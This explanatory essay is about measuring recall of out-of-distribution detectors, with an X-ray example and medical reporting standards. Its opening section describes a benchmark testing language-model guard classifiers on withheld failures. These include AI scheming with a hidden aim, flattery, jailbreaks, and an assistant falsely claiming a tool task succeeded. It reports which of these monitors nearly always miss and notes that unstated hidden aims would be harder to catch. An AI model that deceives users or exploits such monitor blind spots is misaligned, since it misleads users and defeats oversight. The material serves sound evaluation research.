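Withholding failures from training is harder with language models, because developers train commercial safety classifiers on huge collections of known failures, which may already include any failure that researchers can think of. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), appeared in May 2026.

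Feng and colleagues trained a guard model to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Their main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from an existing dataset, and a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. They tested the guard model on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training set. They chose the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations scored above it.

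Recall here means the share of unsafe conversations caught. The table gives the results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, alone and with OOD detectors added:

| Unsafe conversations | Number | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 784 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
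| Controlling advice | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% with the guard model alone to 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages include the in-distribution row; over only the seven withheld kinds, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Letting the guard model alone flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% had a similar effect, raising its published average to 44.1%.

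To combine the scores, they added a multiple of the OOD score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on in-distribution unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the withheld kinds. Adding detectors also helped small models perform comparably to large ones. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 30% on the withheld kinds, while a guard model with 32 billion parameters averaged 28% without detectors.

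The failures that the detector nearly always missed look ordinary for most of their length. In one, a user asks for a music playlist, the software returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few odd words barely change it. Flattery raises it much more because it runs through an entire reply.

Training on more kinds of failure improved recall much more for some held-out kinds than for others. When Feng and colleagues added six of the kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh, recall rose from 37% to 82% when the seventh was scheming, but only from 0% to 2% when it was insecure code.

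Each recall figure is precise for its own test set. For example, none of the 1,998 insecure-code conversations were caught, so the true recall on conversations like these is below about 0.15%. But the tests cover only seven kinds of failure, so they give a much less precise estimate of recall on a new kind. If the seven were a random sample of all possible kinds, the 95% interval for the guard model's average recall on new kinds would be roughly 2% to 61%. They aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose failures that people already knew about.

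The test on harmless unfamiliar conversations used 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to the 98.4% mentioned earlier. Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The share flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

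This is an easy fix for a known problem, although 7.6% is still well above the 1% target. It also means Swahili was no longer unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform on Tamil or Welsh.

Five of MOOD's seven test sets of withheld failures were custom-made for the benchmark, so they may differ from real failures. In one scheming conversation, for example, the assistant states in its private reasoning that its goal is to subtly encourage self-harm. A real system with a hidden aim might not state it, and would then be harder to catch.

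Feng and colleagues checked that the test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so neither feature alone identifies a test conversation. They also had a language model search the training data for each withheld kind of conversation. For controlling advice, the kind with the highest recall, it found matches in 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations, compared with at most 2.9% for the other kinds. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the searching model.

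### Later dates, new sites and recorded incidents

Splitting data by date is closer to what happens in use. The company trains and calibrates on images from before June, freezes the model and threshold, and tests on outliers that arrived afterwards. These outliers come in the mixture that occurs in use, including kinds that nobody thought to withhold. However, the company has to wait for them to arrive, and someone has to find and label them. If only 30 turn up, the interval will be as wide as the one above.

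The company can split the data by site in the same way, developing the system on all the hospitals but one and testing it on the one left out. This shows whether recall on foot X-rays or side-on views carries over to a place with different staff and equipment. It can also show that the false-positive rate is wrong at the new site, so the company should report recall and the false-positive rate together. Repeating the test for each hospital gives a spread of results, which is more useful for predicting performance at a new hospital than one pooled figure.

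Recorded incidents are the easiest real outliers to obtain, if the company kept the original images. The company runs the frozen detector over these images and counts how many are flagged. But an incident log contains only what somebody noticed. Suppose 100 outliers arrive, the current detector flags 37, and radiologists notice ten of the other 63. The log then has 47 incidents, and replaying it gives the current detector a recall of 79% instead of the true 37%, because most of the incidents were logged only after that detector found them.

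The company should therefore record how each incident came to light and leave out those found by the detector under test. That leaves the ten that radiologists noticed, all of which the current detector missed. The company can fairly test a new detector on them, though ten cases is a small sample, and outliers that radiologists notice may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. Incidents that engineers have already used to improve the system are no longer held out and belong in a separate regression test.

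### Running the detector silently

In a silent run, the detector scores live inputs alongside the working system, but nobody acts on its alarms. The company sees real traffic in its real proportions and learns right away how many alarms to expect, without interrupting care or training staff to ignore them. A silent run also prevents alarms from changing the data that follow, as would happen if an alarm led a technician to retake an X-ray.

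A silent run allows a fair comparison of two detectors' recall, though by itself it can't measure the recall of either, since the missed outliers are still among the unflagged images. Both detectors run silently on the same images at the same false-positive rate, and reviewers check every image that either one flags. If detector A catches 37 outliers and detector B catches 50, B's recall is 1.35 times A's, however many outliers both missed.

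The total number of outliers can be estimated from the overlap, as ecologists do when they catch and tag animals twice, but this usually underestimates the total and so overstates recall. The formula assumes that the detectors miss outliers independently, when an outlier that is hard for one is usually hard for the other too. For example, if 25 outliers appear on both lists, the formula gives 37 × 50 / 25 = 74 outliers in all, and a recall of 50% for A. If there were really 100 outliers, A's recall would be 37%.

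Silent running also raises an ethical problem. If a reviewer sees that the classifier has given a dangerous answer on a current patient's image, the company can't just record the error. Before the run begins, the company needs a rule for intervening.

### Auditing inputs that the detector didn't flag

To measure recall on live traffic, someone has to look at images the detector passed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) addresses the same problem in document search, where checking every document would cost too much. Searchers take one random sample from the retrieved documents and another from the rest, then use the samples to estimate how many relevant documents each set contains. The X-ray company already checks all its alarms, so it needs to sample only the images the detector passed.

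On the day with 37% recall described earlier, there are 63 outliers among the 98,964 unflagged images. A random audit of 1,000 of these images would find 0.64 outliers on average, and would find none about half the time. Finding none rules out only a share of outliers above about 0.3%, or 296 images, so recall could be as low as 11%, even though the company might conclude that it is 100%. If the audit finds one, the company would estimate that it missed 99 outliers and that recall is 27%. It would need to audit about 4,600 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one outlier.

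Lawyers who search large document collections use the term *elusion* for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For the company, an error of two percentage points is nearly 2,000 images, about 30 times the number of outliers it is looking for.

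The company can find more outliers by auditing more heavily just below the threshold, where they are more common. Suppose scores follow the bell curves used earlier, with normal images averaging 0 and outliers averaging 2. The 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged images then contain about 30 of the 63 missed outliers. The company audits 500 of these and 500 of the rest:

| Unflagged images | Number | Missed outliers | Audited | Outliers found, on average | Weight of each |
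|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 30 | 500 | 3.0 | 10 |
| The rest | 93,964 | 33 | 500 | 0.18 | 188 |

The weight is one divided by the probability of being audited. An image from the first row had a 1 in 10 chance, so each outlier found there stands for ten. If p_i is the probability of auditing image i, then

estimated recall = flagged outliers / (flagged outliers + Σ 1/p_i),

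where the sum covers the outliers found in the audit. If the company finds three outliers in the first row and none in the second, it estimates 30 misses and a recall of 37/67, or 55%. If it also finds one in the second row, the estimate jumps to 218 misses and a recall of 15%.

The split audit finds at least one outlier 96% of the time, compared with 47% for a simple random audit of the same size, so the company is more likely to see examples of what it is missing. But its estimate of the number of misses is no more precise. The standard deviation is about 80 for both audits, because the rare finds far from the threshold carry so much weight in the split audit. If 57 of the 63 misses were just below the threshold, the standard deviation would be about half as large. Skipping the low-scoring images would give a steady estimate of 30 misses, but it would always overstate recall.

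The precision of these estimates depends mostly on the number of images audited. If traffic stayed the same for a month and the company audited 1,000 images a day in this way, it could estimate misses at roughly 34 to 92 a day and recall at 29% to 52%. The audit would take 1,000 hours at two minutes an image. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, reduce the labelling needed by updating the sampling probabilities as labels come in, so that later samples concentrate on the items most informative about the chosen measure.

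The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they mistook 0.1% of normal images for outliers, a simple random audit of 1,000 images would produce one false outlier on average, more than the 0.64 real ones. A second person should confirm each outlier before it enters the calculation.

### Setting the threshold to limit missed outliers

Once experts are labelling live inputs, the company can use their labels to choose the threshold as well as to estimate recall. Vishwakarma and colleagues and *ASAT* both do this. Both call normal inputs positive, so a false positive is an outlier accepted as normal, and the false-positive rate of at most 5% that they promise means a recall of at least 95% for outliers.

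In Vishwakarma and colleagues' method, experts label every flagged input and a random 20% of the others. A confirmed outlier from the random sample counts five times, as in the audit above. The method uses these counts to estimate the share of outliers missed at each threshold, then picks the highest threshold at which the estimate plus a margin for chance is no more than 5%. The margin is wide at first, so experts start by checking everything, and the threshold rises as they confirm more outliers.

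In simulations where outliers made up 20% of inputs, the method needed 1,770 inputs before it could let any pass unreviewed. With 2.5% outliers, it needed 14,167. Both totals include about 354 confirmed outliers, far more than the 59 needed for a single test, because the margin has to cover every threshold and every moment at which the system might change the threshold. The number was this high even though the simulations used a narrower margin than the one in the proof, with constants tuned by experiment.

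For the X-ray company, 354 outliers would take three and a half days to arrive, and staff would have to check all 354,000 images that came in during that time. After that, they would still audit nearly a fifth of the unflagged images. If outlier scores average 2, a threshold that catches 95% of outliers would also raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 36%. The method suits settings where outliers are fairly common and missing one has very serious consequences.

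*ASAT* tries to lower that false-positive rate by improving the score. It periodically trains a small network on the confirmed outliers and switches to that network's score if it lets clearly more normal inputs through. In tests with CIFAR-10 as normal data, it kept misses below 5% while the outliers stayed the same, and eventually let more normal images through than any threshold on the original score could.

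When the outliers changed to a kind closer to the normal data, the miss rate temporarily rose above 5%. In one such test, it rose further than with a fixed score because the network had specialized in detecting the old outliers. Using only recent outliers shortened these periods but left a wider margin, so more normal images went to review.

The proof in *ASAT* covers a more cautious version of the method than the one tested. In the proof, the outliers used to estimate misses must have arrived after the current score was trained, for the same reason that a calibration set must be separate from training data. The experiments instead reused all the outliers collected so far. The proof also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. The tests used outliers with new content, such as photos of other objects, so they don't show how the method would handle a change in image quality, such as one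 caused by a new scanner.

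## Stating how much recall the evidence supports

Suppose the X-ray company's test report reads "95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, on synthetic outliers". A hospital wants to know what share of real outliers the detector will catch. Even if the 95% figure is accurate, the hospital can't infer that share from it without further assumptions.

### Bounds for untested kinds

If the kinds of outlier that the generator imitates make up 60% of the real ones, and the 95% recall carries over to them, the detector catches at least 0.60 × 95% = 57% of all real outliers. Its recall on the other 40% is unknown, so overall recall could be anywhere from 57%, if it misses them all, to 97%, if it catches them all.

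In general, if the tested kinds make up a share c of real outliers and recall on them is r, overall recall lies between cr and cr + (1 − c). The gap between these bounds is 1 − c, so the company can narrow it only by testing more kinds, not by generating more synthetic outliers of the same kinds. The 60% share is usually an estimate too. If 30 outliers in a random sample of 50 real ones were of the tested kinds, the 95% interval for the share is 45% to 74%. At 45%, the bounds on overall recall widen to 43% and 98%.

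The assumption that recall carries over is hard to defend, given how often detectors have done worse on real outliers. Without it, the lower bound falls quickly:

| Recall on real outliers of the tested kinds | Lowest overall recall | Highest overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 97% |
| 80% | 48% | 88% |
| 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 37% | 22% | 62% |
| Unknown | 0% | 100% |

Medical testing has a similar practice for results that are neither positive nor negative. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against discarding them. One option is to calculate performance twice, counting all the unclear results as positive and then all as negative. Pavlou and colleagues prefer to count every unclear result against the test. In a review of heart scans they cite, this rule gave an area under the curve of 0.93, while more lenient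 rules gave 0.96 to 0.99. The equivalent for an OOD detector is to report only the lower bound.

Improving the last row of the table requires an assumption that links synthetic outliers to real ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) proposes learning the size of the error from earlier cases that had both kinds of data. The team subtracts the synthetic result from the real one in each earlier case, then adds the most extreme differences to the new synthetic result.

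In the machine-fault study, for example, the real AUROC for the GPT-4 faults was 0.02 to 0.28 lower than the synthetic one across five types of machine. If a sixth type is exchangeable with those five, it has a one-in-six chance of having the largest gap. A synthetic AUROC of 0.85 on the sixth would therefore support a real AUROC of at least 0.57 with 83% probability. Raising the probability to 95% would take 19 earlier types.

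Tan and Zrnic tested the method on opinion surveys, using a language model to imitate the respondents, with 33 earlier questions to learn from. Intervals computed as if the generated answers were real were too narrow and missed the true averages, while the widened intervals contained them at the intended rate. Exchangeability is a strong assumption for outliers, though, because a team has earlier results only for the kinds of outlier it knew how to imitate, and the next kind may be one nobody has thought of.

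### Reweighting by kind

If the company has a recall figure for every kind of outlier, it can calculate overall recall by multiplying each figure by that kind's share of real outliers and adding the results. In the earlier three-kind example, where 70% of real outliers came from a new scanner and recall on those was 20%, overall recall was 40%.

The company may know the shares only roughly. If the new scanner accounts for between 50% and 80% of outliers, and side-on views remain twice as common as limbs, overall recall is between 33% and 53%. The recall figures are also uncertain. If the 20% recall for the new scanner came from 30 images, its 95% interval would be 8% to 39%, which alone would put overall recall anywhere from 31% to 53%. More real images from the scanner would narrow the estimate of overall recall far more than extra limb X-rays would.

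Reweighting assumes that the tested examples of each kind are as easy to detect as those that will arrive in deployment. It corrects for an unrealistic mix of kinds, but not for an unrealistic mix of mild and severe cases within a kind.

### Recall against severity

*Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* (Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues, 2018) compares a simulated quick cholesterol test with a laboratory measurement. A result of 5.7 mmol/L or more counted as high. The quick test's sensitivity was 95% in a validation sample with values from 2.9 to 8.9 mmol/L, but 84% in a simulated primary-care sample where most values were close to the cut-off. The test's measurement error and its accuracy within each narrow band of cholesterol were almost the same in both samples. Someone who knows how a clinic's patients are spread across the bands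 can therefore calculate the overall accuracy to expect there.

An OOD test can report results by severity in the same way. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error in simulated environments. One test made increasingly large changes to how the environment responded to the system's actions. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.61 at the mildest setting to 0.71, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.93. A team whose real outliers were nearly all mild would learn little from the average of 0.79. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, where the area under the precision-recall curve for softmax probability rose from 0.56 at the lowest of five severity levels to 0.75 at the highest. Neither measure gives recall at a particular threshold, so a team with a 1% false-positive target should plot recall at its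 own threshold for each severity level.

Aircraft inspectors have long used such curves to show the probability of detecting a crack as a function of its size, with confidence limits. According to AFGROW's guidance, estimating the curve requires inspecting representative structures with cracks of known size. Artificial flaws raise the same concern as synthetic outliers. A project at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, compared machined notches and manufactured cracks with natural ones, partly to find rough "knockdown" factors for adjusting detection estimates. A single knockdown factor would have worked badly for the machine faults described earlier.

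The curve carries over only if real outliers are as detectable as synthetic ones at the same severity, so the choice of scale matters. Noise level is easy to measure but may have little to do with harm. *MOOD* (2026), a materials-science benchmark unrelated to the language-model benchmark of the same name, measures a shift by how much the model's own error grows:

log₁₀(error on OOD inputs / error on normal inputs).

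A doubling of the model's error gives a value of 0.30 on this scale. The error grew on average in only 153 of the benchmark's 264 settings, which means that many of the benchmark's "outliers" did not make the model's predictions worse. The scale requires the right answers for the OOD inputs, so a team can apply it only after the fact.

### Correcting synthetic results with a few real ones

A small number of real outliers can correct the bias in a large synthetic test if each real one has a synthetic counterpart. Suppose the company has a list of 2,050 combinations of scanner and settings that hospitals are about to start using. It simulates an image for each, then obtains real images for 50 combinations chosen at random. The detector flags 90% of the 2,000 simulated images that have no real counterpart. Among the 50 pairs, it flags 46 simulated images (92%) but only 20 real ones (40%). The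 corrected estimate is

90% + (40% − 92%) = 38%.

This is called prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general form:

(λ/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − λf_i).

The first sum covers the N unpaired synthetic results, and the second covers the n pairs. Real results are written y and synthetic ones f. Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the synthetic results. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, however biased the synthetic results are.

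The precision gained from the synthetic results depends on their correlation ρ with the real ones. With the best λ and a very large synthetic sample, they reduce the variance by a fraction ρ² compared with using real results alone, by a standard formula that *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reviews. In the scanner example, the correlation can't exceed 0.24, even if the detector flags the simulated version of every real image it catches. At that limit, the variance falls by 6% and the interval narrows by only 3%. When a detector flags almost every synthetic outlier, the results barely vary, so they can't show which real ones it will miss. Using the scores for the simulated images instead of yes-or-no flags might help, because the method accepts any prediction of the real result.

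In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on robot arms that move objects from one place to another. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, using 60 objects for the paired tests and up to 700 more in simulation. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter. In another test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

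The correction assumes that the real cases are a random sample from the same population as the rest. Badithela and colleagues met this assumption only approximately, because their extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The X-ray company would violate it by using the real outliers that radiologists happened to notice.

Tan and Zrnic's method also uses a small real sample but doesn't need pairs. The team calculates one 97.5% interval from the real outliers and another from the synthetic ones, widening the second based on past errors as before. The overlap is a valid 95% interval if the assumptions behind both intervals hold.

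### What a purely synthetic test can support

One synthetic example is enough to prove that a detector misses a particular fault, as long as the example could really occur. If the detector accepts a completely white image as normal, the company knows that a broken camera could go unnoticed, even if it has no information about the mix of real outliers.

A fixed synthetic set is also useful for checking updates to the detector. Suppose the old version catches 950 of 1,000 synthetic outliers and the new one catches 910, with both thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. If the new version misses 60 that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company should find out what changed before releasing the update. It shouldn't report that recall in use has fallen by four points, because the new version may only have stopped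 responding to traces left by the generator. The set should include mild outliers, because a detector can get much worse and still catch all the extreme ones.

Synthetic faults also have a known starting time, so a team can measure how long a detector takes to respond. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, where each fault lasted 334 steps, average delays for seven detectors ranged from 49 to 262 steps. Synthetic tests also sometimes rank detectors correctly. They did so for birds and flowers but not for product defects.

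### Reporting standards for medical tests

Medical researchers have worked out rules for most of these problems. The FDA recommends reporting sensitivity as both a fraction and a percentage, with a 95% interval, and giving results separately for each site and relevant subgroup. It also advises against pooling in results from people outside the population the test is intended for, and notes that adding subjects does not reduce bias.

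The FDA reserves the word "sensitivity" for studies that compare a new test with the best available method of diagnosis. If researchers use a lesser method for comparison, they must call the same calculation "positive percent agreement". Similarly, a company with only synthetic results could call its figure a "detection rate on synthetic outliers" and keep "recall" for results on real outliers.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of diagnostic accuracy should report, because sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties". The items include how severe the patients' disease was and whether the researchers chose the cut-off in advance. Choosing it after seeing the results can exaggerate performance, especially in small studies (Pavlou and colleagues). *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial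 intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to AI. It also includes where the data came from and whether they represent the population in which the test will be used. None of its items mentions synthetic cases, so an OOD report also needs to state who made the generator of synthetic outliers and whether the team used it to tune the detector.

Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% included the basic table of test results against true diagnoses.

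### A model report

For the X-ray company, a report along these lines could fit in one table. The figures are made up:

| Images | Source | Number flagged | Rate (95% interval) | Generator made by | Used in tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Real, collected after calibration | 58 of 5,000 | False positives: 1.2% (0.9% to 1.5%) | – | No |
| Limb X-rays | Real | 99 of 100 | Recall: 99% (95% to 100%) | – | No |
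| Side-on chest X-rays | Real | 80 of 100 | Recall: 80% (71% to 87%) | – | No |
| New scanner | Real, one model | 6 of 30 | Recall: 20% (8% to 39%) | – | No |
| New scanner | Synthetic | 600 of 1,000 | Detection rate: 60% (57% to 63%) | Detector's developers | Yes |
| Other kinds | None | Not tested | Unknown | – | – |

The recall interval is much narrower for the synthetic scanner images than for the real ones, but the two intervals don't overlap. The developers tuned the detector on images from their own generator, which could have raised the 60% recall. The real images all come from one scanner model, so their interval doesn't cover the variation between scanner models.

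If the three tested kinds make up 90% of real outliers, in the same proportions as before, the company can claim overall recall between 36% and 46%. Allowing for the small number of real scanner images widens this range to about 28% to 58%.
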